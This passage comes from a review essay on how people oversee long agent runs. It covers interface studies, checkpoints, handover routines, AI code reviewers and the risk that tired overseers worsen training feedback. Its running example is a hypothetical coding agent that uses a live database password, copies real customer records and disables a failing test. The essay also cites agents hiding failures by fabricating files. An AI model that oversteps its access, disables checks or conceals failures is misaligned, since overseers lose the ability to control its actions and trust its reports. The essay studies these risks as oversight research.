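| Wrong answers that people accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time when they caught an error | 4 min 31 s | 3 min 50 s |
| Confidence when they accepted a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The paper gives accuracy as percentages, but the counts can be calculated from its averages. By those counts, people caught no more errors with the new interface than with the ordinary trace. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from their judgments of right answers, two of which people had rejected with the ordinary trace.

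People who caught an error did so 41 seconds sooner, but with so few people this could be chance (−0.65 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −1.54 to 0.12). People who accepted a wrong answer were more confident, by 0.85 standard deviations (interval 0.01 to 1.88).

With the ordinary trace, people were noticeably less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, but with the new interface they were about equally sure of both. If this holds up in a larger study, it is a serious drawback, because doubt makes an overseer look again.

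The green ticks may be partly responsible, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent had wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. Participants were seeing the agent's claims in a more official-looking form. The researchers also made the checklists and highlights by hand, and an automatic version would add its own mistakes.

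Many participants also redid the task themselves in the browser, which may have hidden a benefit of the new interface. Several said they wouldn't go to that trouble in everyday life. An overseer who doesn't redo the task would depend more on the display than these participants did.

### Showing where a change fits

A developer also needs to know what else a change may affect. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) tested a map of the program for this purpose. A language model reads the project's files and draws at most about eight cards, each showing one thing the software does, joined by arrows with labels such as "feeds into". Cards blink while the agent works on the matching files, and changed cards stay highlighted until the developer's next request. A separate list records every part of the map that has changed.

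Sixteen developers used the same coding agent to add features to a text-formatting program in three 15-minute tasks, each building on the last. Half had the map as well as the chat window. Afterwards, everyone answered questions about the program.

| Median result | With the map | Chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the features they had built (0–16) | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Relationships between parts (0–18) | 7.5 | 4.0 |
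| Exact location of code (0–5) | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Extra time on the later tasks, compared with the first | 0.4 min | 4.5 min |

Overall understanding was similarly low in both groups. Developers with the map did better on relationships and worse on locations, but with eight people per group, either difference could be due to chance. They could also look at the map during the test, so some may have read the relationships off the screen. A language model scored the answers, and no human checked the scores.

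The clearest difference was in pace. Chou and colleagues measured it with Cliff's delta, which compares every person in one group with every person in the other:

δ = share of pairs in which the map user slowed down more − share in which the chat user did

The result was −0.80 (95% interval −0.95 to −0.37), so developers without the map nearly always slowed down more as the project grew. Chou and colleagues think the map helped people carry their understanding from one task to the next. That is plausible, but the groups' scores on the features they had built provide little support for it.

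The map didn't ensure that people checked the agent's changes. It was updated 19 times with the names of affected parts, but participants opened or searched for one of those parts after only nine of the updates. One participant lost track when the agent worked on its own for long stretches, even with the blinking cards. Participants wanted tests and diffs to check whether the code was right.

On the payment project, a map might have shown an arrow from the refund code to the database, which would have been a useful hint about the failing test. It would have shown the finance team's nightly job only if the job's code had been in the same project.

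A graph can also represent the run instead of the program. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) tested this kind of graph on traces of coding agents. Five people used it to answer questions about sets of 25 runs and got 21 of 25 answers right. They preferred it to a plain command-line viewer, but the sample was tiny and everyone used the two viewers in the same order. They also knew what to look for, unlike the payment developer.

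### Following only the agent's path

Watching the agent closely can keep people from noticing what lies outside its path. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied this on manipulative web pages, with tricks such as pre-ticked consent boxes. Twenty-two people did eight short tasks themselves and watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, doing another eight. They could pause the recording or refuse to let it continue.

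Half of the screen showed the agent's plan in words, and the other half showed its actions in the browser. Eight participants described switching between the two and often missing actions. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Several looked only at the product or tab the agent had picked, and one said, "I did not even see other ones."

People were less likely to notice a manipulation when overseeing an agent than when working alone. They reported noticing none in 66% of cases when overseeing, compared with 59% alone. Yet they fell for fewer manipulations when overseeing, doing better on ten of the 16 kinds, the same on four and worse on two. When boxes were ticked in advance, for example, 80% avoided the manipulation when overseeing, compared with 33% when working alone.

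This success was due partly to the agent and partly to participants' caution. They often ended a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions, so they could avoid a trap without seeing it. Stopping readily can make up for some lost awareness, but it also means abandoning runs that were fine.

Tang and colleagues attribute the overload to the split screen, but they didn't compare it with any other display, so the narrowed attention may come from the task of supervising rather than the split screen.

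### What products show on return

Current agent products mostly offer the overseer some mixture of a plan, a log of actions, summaries, links to sources and screenshots. Few of these have had a proper test, and the results so far are not encouraging:

| What the overseer gets | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Session log with summaries and screenshots | Magentic-UI's ordinary display | People accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers |
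| Short written recap with links | The citation view | People correctly judged 12 of 23 wrong answers; most ignored a similar recap in the later interface |
| Plan or task list showing completed steps | The flowchart | People correctly judged 9 of 23 wrong answers |
| Live view beside the agent's plan | The split screen with Operator | Fewer traps, less noticing; no other display for comparison |

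The first three results come from web tasks and apply only loosely to coding agents. A coding agent's task list, for example, differs from a flowchart but has the same weakness, because a tick beside "run the tests" shows only that the agent considers the step finished. None of these tests involved a coding agent that had worked alone for hours.

Screenshots seem more useful for web agents than for coding agents. A screenshot of the cart would have shown how many items were in it, but a screenshot of a terminal window contains text that is more convenient to read in a log.

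### A catch-up screen for the payment run

The best-supported design is a short table of important changes, with a link from each row to the evidence. The table should come from recorded commands and outputs, not from the agent's final report. When the payment developer comes back at five o'clock, the screen would first show their own instruction from two o'clock, to move the service without changing how it behaves. That gives them back the goal they had set aside. Below it would be five rows:

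| Time | What changed | Before | Now | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3:10 | Access to the live database | None | The agent connected with a password from a configuration file | Command and output; database access log |
| 3:12 | Contents of the test database | No real payments | 2,000 real payment records | Copy command |
| 4:00 | Duplicate-refund test | Always passed | Fails occasionally, but only on the new database | Test results from both databases |
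| 4:35 | Duplicate-refund test | Active | Disabled, so 411 of 412 tests run | Edit to the test file |
| 5:00 | Project files | Old version | 61 files changed, including the refund code | Diff |

The "before" column guards against change blindness. Each row would stay highlighted until the overseer had dealt with it, much as rows in CHEX turned grey once the operator had reported the change.

The requirements and assumptions would appear under the table. The requirement "the service behaves as before" would get a question mark, because the test that checks refunds no longer runs. A tick should appear only where a test or a system's own log has confirmed the point. One assumption would read "the failing test is unreliable", labelled as the agent's explanation. Another would be "nothing else uses the old database". The agent never wrote that down, so the screen would need a standard question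 for every database move. The old database's access log might answer it, since the finance team's job would have connected the night before.

Choosing five rows from 340 tool calls is the hard part. Simple rules could pick out new connections, passwords, copied data and disabled tests, but someone has to think of each rule beforehand. If the rules caught 80% of the important events, a developer who read every row would still miss one in five of them, and a tidy screen could leave the developer more confident than before. The display should therefore list the kinds of events the rules detect and state that the table omits several hundred other actions.

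In the freeze probe for this run, a developer who had read the five rows could say which databases the agent had connected to and what had happened to the refund test. The third row would also give them good reason to doubt that the test was merely unreliable. They would still have to work out that a customer who clicks twice might get two refunds.

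## Which ways of organising the work keep an overseer informed?

Even a perfect catch-up screen at five o'clock would have shown the copied customer records almost two hours too late. The payment developer needed a reason to look at ten past three, when the agent found the live password. Teams can create such reasons by how they divide the work, and they can also make people think harder before approving anything. Both measures take time from the person responsible for the run. Evidence that they work is patchy, and the best-documented test with agents used tasks of about four minutes.

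### Planning together and splitting the work

Using the co-planning that Dhanorkar and colleagues describe, the developer and agent might divide the payment service work into four pieces, in order: a copying script that works on invented data, the code that reads payments, refunds, and the switch itself. The developer checks each piece before the agent starts the next.

Splitting the work into smaller changes lets the developer read each one while they still remember what it is for, though the total number of lines stays the same. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 55% of developers found large or multi-file changes by agents difficult to review. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes teams that accepted working code before anyone understood it and later handed its bugs back to the agent because nobody could diagnose them. Participants suggested reviewing earlier, closer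 to the original intention, when there is less code to understand.

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 participants oversee agents that operate websites and programs through the screen, as a person would. The agents worked on live websites under four oversight strategies, some of them based on a plan. The strategies differed in how the person and the agent divided the work and how closely the person was involved. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but once a problematic action was visible, people using those strategies were not correspondingly better at stepping in to correct it.

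The difference matters because harm depends on both:

chance of harm = chance that the agent does something wrong × chance that the overseer doesn't correct it

A plan can make a run safer by steering the agent, without leaving the overseer any better informed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent goes wrong in 40% of runs and the overseer corrects a quarter of those cases. Harm then follows in 0.40 × 0.75 = 30% of runs. If planning halves the rate at which the agent goes wrong, harm falls to 15%, even though the overseer is no better at noticing trouble. Earlier systems such as Cocoa and CowPilot let people steer an agent as it works. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite findings that these systems perform better than fully autonomous agents, but the findings are about task performance and don't show that people know more about what the agent did.

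The live password showed that a plan can't cover everything an agent will come across. Data & Society (2026), a research institute, points out that things can also go wrong earlier, when a goal becomes a plan. In the payment run, nobody turned "don't change how the service behaves" into a step for checking the finance team's nightly job. Splitting the work can also hide faults. The refund fault comes from the code and the new database together, so a developer who approved each separately might have found nothing wrong with either.

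### Checkpoints instead of constant approval

Asking permission for every action interrupts people far too often. At the rate in OpenAI's illustrative sample, the payment run would bring about 24 prompts. If the developer considered each one carefully, taking 3 minutes to catch up and 4 minutes to decide, the prompts would take up 2.8 hours of a three-hour run. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models the reviewer as someone who tires, and in that model, sending the reviewer more actions can make the system less safe.

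One option is for the agent to stop only at a few chosen points. Mitchell and colleagues recommend batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then presents all the changes together. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends stopping when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's ordinary scope.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out where to put checkpoints to save the most time. They first watched eight people use real agents. When a result looked wrong, people usually read from the beginning until they found the first bad step, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. A frequent error was a mismatch between the agent's description and what it had done, such as "click July 4th" beside a screenshot with 9 July selected,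 so a checkpoint should show the actual state of the work.

For each stretch between checkpoints, the expected time is roughly

time to check + chance of an error × (time to find it + time to correct it + time to redo the work)

The longer an agent works between checks, the more likely it is to make an error. If it gets each step right 91% of the time, it has a 31% chance of making at least one error within four steps (1 − 0.91⁴) and a 68% chance within twelve. An algorithm finds the schedule of checks with the lowest total by working backwards from the last step.

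Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise simulated agents that shopped, edited images or played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with scheduled checkpoints and 265 seconds when people checked only at the end, a saving of 13.5%. Nearly all of the benefit came from early mistakes, which took about 29% less time to deal with. Mistakes in the middle took about 2% less time, and late mistakes took 4.5% more. Each check was also 38% quicker, because people had to consider only the latest steps. Thirty-nine of the 48 people preferred the checkpoints.

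This is good evidence that checkpoints save time when agents often fail, but the study didn't measure what people understood. Six of each person's seven trials contained an error, so they had good reason to look closely. Today's agents make fewer mistakes on tasks like these, so the formula would produce fewer checkpoints. More than three quarters of the time was the agent's working time, which matters little to a developer who is busy with something else.

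However, the formula counts only time, so it gives a leaked password the same weight as a wrong item in a shopping cart. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. In the payment run, hourly checks would have come ten minutes before the agent used the live password and fifty minutes after. A rule that the agent must stop before connecting to any live system would have caught the problem in time. Chen and colleagues' findings give some support for this, since whether participants intervened depended partly on whether a risky moment was recognisable as one that needed their judgement.

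### Taking part of the job back

Another way to keep people involved is to return some of the work to them temporarily. Human-factors researchers call this adaptive automation. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested it in a flight simulator in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*. In three half-hour sessions, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system looked after the engines, and they had to notice when that system failed.

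All participants were poor at noticing failures for the first 40 minutes. Some then did the engine task manually for ten minutes before handing it back to the automation. Afterwards, they detected significantly more failures than those whose task stayed automated throughout. The improvement was similar whether everyone in a group took over at a fixed time or only those who had been monitoring badly did.

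A later experiment by Kaber and Endsley (2004) is less encouraging. They varied how much of the task the computer did and how long it controlled the task before the person took over again. Awareness depended mainly on how much the computer did, while the timing mostly affected workload. Taking back the work for ten minutes may therefore improve people's monitoring without improving their understanding of the whole task.

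A developer can't easily "take over" a coding agent's work for ten minutes in the same sense, because they would first have to understand it. But they can keep one part of the work for themselves. In the payment run, the obvious part to keep is the failing refund test, because the reason it failed mattered most. Finding the cause might take an hour, but the developer would understand it far better than from a summary. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) quotes a student who followed a similar rule on a small scale, rewriting AI-generated code and making sure they understood it before using it. This is one person's account, and rewriting a 61-file diff would cancel out much of the time the agent saved.

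Regular practice may also protect the skill that oversight depends on. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control a plant by hand for a short period each shift, and Mitchell and colleagues propose the same kind of exercise for people who oversee agents.

### Asking for a judgement before the approval

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people think when they would otherwise take a shortcut. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three in *To Trust or to Think*. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose how to replace an ingredient with one lower in carbohydrates. An AI offered suggestions, which were sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide before seeing the suggestion, some saw it only if they asked, and some had to wait for it.

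People followed wrong suggestions less often under these conditions than when the AI simply gave its suggestion with an explanation. They also liked these conditions less, and rated the most helpful ones worst. The conditions mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may not be the people who need help most.

Choosing an ingredient takes seconds, and the participants could judge the whole answer at a glance. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment closer to agent work, in which 214 people judged an AI's plan for a writing task and the resulting draft. Three of the five tasks contained a planted error. One group answered multiple-choice questions about the assumptions behind a step in the plan. Another chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed.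 A third did both exercises, and a control group did neither.

The question about assumptions worked better than the "what if" question. People who answered it judged the work more accurately and accepted fewer faulty drafts, and they found it less demanding than answering both questions. But neither question was clearly better than having none.

A further analysis, adjusted for differences between people and tasks, most likely predicted wrong judgements instead of right ones. As published, it gives the assumptions group less than half the control group's odds of a correct judgement (odds ratio 0.45). But it also reverses the order of the four groups in the raw results, and it shows the faulty drafts as easier to judge than the sound ones, when the raw results show the opposite. If the analysis did predict wrong judgements, the question about assumptions helped considerably, but this can't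 be confirmed from the published paper.

People disliked these questions less than Buçinca and colleagues' results would suggest. In separate interviews with 12 people, seven said the version without questions was the least useful. Two still wanted no questions in their everyday tools because they already had their own way of checking.

The wording of the question probably matters a great deal. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports on 36 people who oversaw an agent's coding work. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about as confident on tasks where people tended to miss the defect as on tasks where people tended to find it. Such a person could honestly answer yes to "Have you checked the refunds?" A better question is "Which test run shows that two simultaneous requests produce only one refund?",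 because the payment developer would look for that run and find that it doesn't exist.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) proposes questions for code reviewers, such as asking them to name the failure they expect before they see the test results. It warns that experienced reviewers may learn to type meaningless answers, and advises against using the questions uniformly. Qiao and colleagues suggest having programmers predict a test result, and reminding them when they accept a large change without opening it. These ideas remain proposals, but several AI products added learning modes in mid-2025 that are meant to keep users thinking. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), nobody has evaluated whether these modes close the gap in understanding.

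### Handing over in a fixed order

Hospitals have a similar problem when one doctor takes over another's patients. The second doctor has missed hours of events and depends on what the first remembers to mention. I-PASS is a handover routine whose five letters stand for the items to cover, in order. In the last step, the person receiving the information has to repeat it back.

| Step | In a hospital | In the payment run |
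|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How sick is the patient? | Is the change safe to release? No: one refund check is off |
| Patient summary | What has happened, and what is the treatment plan? | The service runs on the new database; the agent used a live password and copied 2,000 records |
| Action list | What needs doing, and by when? | Delete the copied records, change the password, restore the test |
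| Situation awareness and contingency planning | What might go wrong, and what then? | Customers may get two refunds; go back to the old database if they do |
| Synthesis by receiver | The new doctor summarises and asks questions | The developer writes down what happened and what they will do next |

*Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer et al., 2014) compares 10,740 admissions from before and after nine hospitals that train children's doctors introduced the I-PASS handover program. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable injuries from medical care fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100, while unpreventable injuries stayed about the same. Spoken handovers took no longer than before, at about two and a half minutes per patient.

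This is the only one of the six practices with good evidence that fewer people came to harm. But the hospitals had no comparison group over the same period, and errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. The hospitals also introduced training, observation and a publicity campaign along with the five-step routine, so it is hard to say how much the routine itself contributed.

The bigger difficulty is that the sender is an agent. A doctor who forgets to mention something usually still knows it and can answer a question, but an agent may have lost the fact altogether or misunderstood it, as the payment agent did with the refund test. It could then fill in every heading confidently and still mislead the developer. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest showing which steps in the log had no counterpart in the plan. A program could list those steps under the second heading without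 relying on the agent's account.

I-PASS should transfer more directly when one overseer replaces another partway through a long run, since the sender and receiver are then both people, as in the hospital. The last step keeps much of its value even when the sender is an agent, because the developer has to put the state of the work into their own words and may find that they can't.

### Planted errors, rotation and limits on runs

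Airports routinely test baggage screeners with planted errors. Software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of an ordinary bag and afterwards identifies it as a test. This measures the screeners' performance, and may also keep them alert by making weapons appear more often. In a laboratory version of baggage screening, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did.

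Mitchell and colleagues propose the same check for overseers of agents. A company would hide a known error in an agent's work, and could give reviewers who miss it a break, a different task or more training. Some reviewers will approve the error, so it has to go into a copy of the work, or the software has to remove it before release. It also has to resemble agents' real mistakes, or reviewers will learn to recognise the tests.

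Measuring one person takes a surprisingly long time. The number of planted errors needed is

n = 1.96² × r × (1 − r) ÷ m²

where r is the share the person catches and m is the margin of error. For someone who catches about 80%, a margin of 10 percentage points takes 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 62 errors, or about three months at one per working day. A team of ten could get the same precision for the whole group in just over a week. Team figures would also ease a worry that Mitchell and colleagues raise, which is that managers might use data on oversight to judge individual employees.

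Rotation, breaks and shifts address fatigue. For long runs, the most relevant evidence comes from *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013), an experiment cited by Mitchell and colleagues. Participants supervised simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours, with something to do only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They were distracted for almost half the time. Yet four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of it, and the second-best kept switching between the vehicles and other things. This is an argument for using checkpoints, which let people do something else and come back at intervals.

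Overseers could work in shifts during a run as long as Blahunka's 14.6-hour night, but facts can get lost at each handover. Some companies add a second person instead. According to *Vibe Coding*, Amazon used two-person review for changes to around 335 critical systems for 90 days. This shows that a large company was willing to spend staff time on the practice, but not how many faults the second reviewer caught.

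The case for limiting parallel runs is based mostly on the fan-out formula from drone research. A team could apply it by requiring developers to review each large run before starting another. The drawback is that agents are idle while the developer reads.

### Which practices have the most direct evidence?

| Practice | Closest test | What improved | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tested with agents** | | | |
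| Planning and splitting | 48 people, agents on live websites | Fewer problematic actions | Whether people know more |
| Checkpoints | 48 people, simulated agents, four-minute tasks | Time to finish; early errors | Awareness; long runs; accurate agents |
| **Tested elsewhere** | | | |
| A question before approval | 214 people, AI plans for writing | One question beat another | Whether either beats no question |
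| Structured handover | Nine hospitals | Fewer errors and injuries | An agent as the sender |
| Taking work back | Flight simulator, 90 minutes | Noticing failures | Understanding of the whole task |
| Planted errors | Baggage screening | A measure of misses; rare targets become less rare | Use on code |
| **Only proposed for agents** | | | |
| Rotation, shifts and run limits | Simulated vehicles, up to four hours | No direct test | Nearly everything |

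The hospital study is larger than all the agent studies combined and measured real injuries, but it looked at doctors communicating with other doctors. The two tests with agents are more directly relevant, though neither showed that an overseer ended up with a more accurate understanding of what happened during the run.

### What two practices would cost on the payment run

Checkpoints and questions before approval suit the payment run best, because they would catch different problems. At two o'clock, the developer tells the agent to stop before it connects to any live system, before it disables a test, and once the copying script works. At five, the developer must answer three questions before accepting the change. The minutes are estimates and assume 3 minutes for getting one's bearings, as in the earlier example.

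| When | What the developer does | Added minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | Agrees on the stages and the stopping rules | 10 |
| 3:10 | Refuses the live password and tells the agent to use invented data | 7 |
| About 3:30 | Checks the copying script's results | 10 |
| 4:35 | Looks at why the refund test fails before deciding whether to disable it | 20 |
| 5:00 | Writes down what could go wrong in such a move, before opening the final report | 4 |
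| 5:04 | Links to the test run that shows a refund goes out only once | 8 |
| 5:12 | Names every other system that reads the old database, using its access log | 8 |
| | **Total** | **67** |

The checkpoints take 47 minutes and the questions take 20, while reading the whole diff and trace takes about six hours. The last question should also reveal the finance team's nightly job. The stop at 3:10 would keep the customer records where they belong. The stop at 4:35 gives the developer a good chance of understanding the refund fault, though they could still glance at the word "flaky" and agree.

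Under the earlier rule, spending 67 minutes is worthwhile if more than 5.6% of such runs contain a serious error, again assuming that the check finds half of these errors and that each missed error results in 40 lost hours. Stopping rules also produce false alarms, and four of these at 7 minutes each would raise the total to 95 minutes and the threshold to 7.9%. An error rate above 7.9% seems quite possible for a database migration that handles customers' money. The developer should skip nearly all of this checking when the task is only to change the colour of a button.

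The agent also has to wait for the developer to answer its questions. If the developer is in a meeting from three until four, the run stops for 50 minutes, and the developer either finishes work later or goes home before the agent finishes.

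## When can an overseer do without the details?

Stopping the payment run three times and answering three questions would take the developer about an hour. Many developers would say they don't need to know most of what an agent does. The head of a software department is responsible for thousands of changes a year and reads very few of them. Tests catch many errors, AI reviewers catch more, and each new model makes fewer mistakes. On this view, an overseer should set the goal, check the outcome and look into a run only when something seems wrong.

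Some AI laboratories already work roughly like this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who says Anthropic is moving toward a stage in which "you steer by intent and monitor by exception". It also quotes OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

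An overseer is only partly like a manager. A manager can do without the details of a change because they can ask the developer who wrote it, who usually understands it and will have to repair it if it breaks. If an agent wrote the change and the developer didn't read it, there may be nobody to ask.

### A company that doubled its output

The best evidence that people can safely check less comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code.

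Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI may not explain the whole increase. He et al. compared developers with their coworkers in the same month and could link a 1.46-fold increase to each developer's own use of AI. Developers don't seem to have raised the count by splitting up their work, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

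Human review didn't keep up with the company's pull requests, which grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. If the 89% also held in early 2025, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold (3.1 × 32% ÷ 11%). The remaining human reviews also became less detailed, as the share of pull requests with a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

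Yet the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues read this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They tracked how heavily developers used the tools but not how long the agents' runs lasted, so their results can't show whether long runs are as safe as short ones.

### What a revert rate leaves out

The measure is simple:

revert share = pull requests that undo an earlier change ÷ all pull requests

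If the share of changes that are reverted stays constant, doubling output doubles the number of reverts. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold, so the share fell by about a fifth even though developers were undoing more changes.

Developers can also repair a fault without reverting anything. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall. He et al. couldn't tell whether the faults were old or came from new AI-written code. They found that in the two weeks after an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than a new feature. That is mildly reassuring, but a colleague may make the fix instead, and some faults take longer than two weeks to appear.

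A company that checks its agents' work less may revert fewer changes simply because it notices fewer faults.

A low revert rate is good evidence that changes aren't breaking things quickly and visibly, but weak evidence about everything else. The payment run, for example, might not lead to any reverts. When a customer complains about a double refund, the developer will probably patch the refund code, because undoing a 61-file move that colleagues have started to build on would be far more work. The finance team would repair its nightly job in its own project. Deleting the copied customer records wouldn't change any code.

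### How much do AI reviewers catch?

If people read less code, they rely more on the AI reviewers that read it for them. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these reviewers are good enough for a "lights-off" factory, in which AI writes and reviews the code with little or no human supervision.

The test used bugs that people had found in real projects, each traced back to the pull request that introduced it. An AI reviewer received the project as it stood at the time, without being told that there was a bug, and wrote a ranked list of problems. A review counted as a success if the known bug was among its first five findings. The test had 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two very large projects at one company.

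On the open-source tasks, the best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of the bugs. A model released about five months earlier caught 47.7%. Each review took about ten minutes and cost $2.97. The reviewer found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before the change went in, and 64.2% of those that people found only later.

Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1%. Nobody actually tested them together. Half of the tasks used bugs that human reviewers had caught and half used bugs they had missed, so the figure follows from the design:

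0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 64.2% = 82.1%

It assumes that people still review as carefully as they did before they had an AI reviewer, but at the company He and colleagues studied, they reviewed less. Yang and colleagues also cite a controlled study in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to find more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved them no time. A benchmark of known bugs also can't include bugs that nobody has found yet.

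Two other benchmarks from 2026 give lower figures:

| Benchmark | What the AI reviewer had to find | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, October | Bugs that people found before or after the change went in | 71.9% |
| Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, November | One known defect in each of 174 pull requests | About 33% |
| *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), March | Issues that human reviewers had raised | About 40% |

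Better models and better access to the project probably explain much of the gap. Pereira and colleagues mostly tested older or smaller models that worked from the diff, while Yang and colleagues' reviewers could search the whole project and run it. In Pereira and colleagues' test, 78% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, were useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects. A team that judged it by how sensible its comments sounded would have trusted it far too much.

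The best reviewers are weakest at catching bugs that aren't visible in the diff, such as the refund fault in the payment run. Their performance dropped by up to 25.5% on the company's private projects, partly because only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source tasks. After adjusting for other differences, Yang and colleagues found that the odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high if it was visible in the diff. A reviewer that caught half of the hidden bugs would therefore catch about 72% of the visible ones.

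Across six leading models, the reviewers opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of cases but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They mostly read and searched, and ran code in only 8% of their steps. Some also accepted what the code's author had written. In one task from the Selenium project, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment and the pull request's description both stated what the code was meant to do. An AI reviewer would very likely notice that the payment agent had disabled a test, but it might accept that the test was "flaky", as the developer did.

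Even an imperfect reviewer considerably raises the error rate at which a developer's own check is worthwhile. Under the earlier rule, the developer's 67 minutes of checking are worthwhile if more than 5.6% of such runs contain a serious error. If an AI reviewer has already removed 72% of those errors, the original rate has to be above 20% (5.6 ÷ 0.28). The rate is surely lower than that for most everyday changes, so it is often right to leave the details to tests and an AI reviewer.

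The calculation assumes, though, that the remaining errors are typical. They are more likely to be ones that don't show in the diff, and some of those waste a lot of time. If a missed error wastes 400 hours instead of 40, the threshold falls back to 2%. Yang and colleagues similarly would accept lights-off operation only for narrow changes with minor consequences.

### Does overseeing wear out the overseer?

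Mitchell and colleagues object to the whole arrangement because, they argue, an overseer who relies on agents gradually loses the abilities that oversight requires ("Oversight degrades the overseer"). If so, a developer who skips the details today may be unable to judge them when they matter.

Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style, or just the presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate. In other studies, people preferred and trusted models that agreed with them too readily, and gave good ratings to conversations that left their beliefs further from reality. Together with older research on automation, these findings make it plausible that overseers become worse at judging agents while feeling well served by them.

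However, most of these studies are about chatbots, and some lasted only one session. Mitchell and colleagues describe no study that tested people before and after months of overseeing agents. Their slogan also blurs the difference between overseeing agents and no longer practicing a skill. A developer who stops writing code loses practice even if they oversee nothing, and one who reads an agent's changes closely may well keep more skill than one who approves them unread. The evidence against careless oversight is therefore stronger than the evidence against oversight in general.

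Their second claim, a "potential" feedback loop, is a conjecture. Companies train models on human feedback and often judge agents by how users respond. A tired overseer approves quickly, and the company may count that approval as a success. Training could then favour whatever wins quick approval, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next overseer even less careful.

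An invented example shows how the first step could work. Suppose 10% of an agent's plans are faulty and overseers approve all the good ones. Alert overseers reject 60% of the faulty plans, so 4.3% of the plans they approve are faulty (0.04 ÷ 0.94). Tired overseers reject only 10% of the faulty plans, which raises that share to 9.1% (0.09 ÷ 0.99). A company that trained on the tired overseers' approvals would reward more than twice as many faulty plans per approval as one that trained on the alert overseers' approvals.

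Nobody has shown the complete loop in a deployed product. Researchers would have to find that approvals become less reliable as people tire, that developers train on those approvals anyway, and that the agent's style changes as a result. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for the change in style by tracking whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its overseer shows signs of fatigue. They also warn that an agent able to predict what its overseer won't inspect could hide problems there. One study they cite found agents concealing failures, for instance by fabricating files, but that isn't evidence that the agents had learned where people don't look.

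One of the three objections that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The difference between results and actions is real, but the reply relies partly on developers' own accounts of losing focus and on brain recordings of people writing essays, so it doesn't rule out that experienced overseers will learn what to check.

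They partly agree that better tools will solve the problem, but they object that explanations only help people who still have the skill and attention to evaluate them, and that no interface removes the fatigue of a long session. The display tests described earlier support these objections, since a tidier screen made people more confident without helping them catch more wrong answers.

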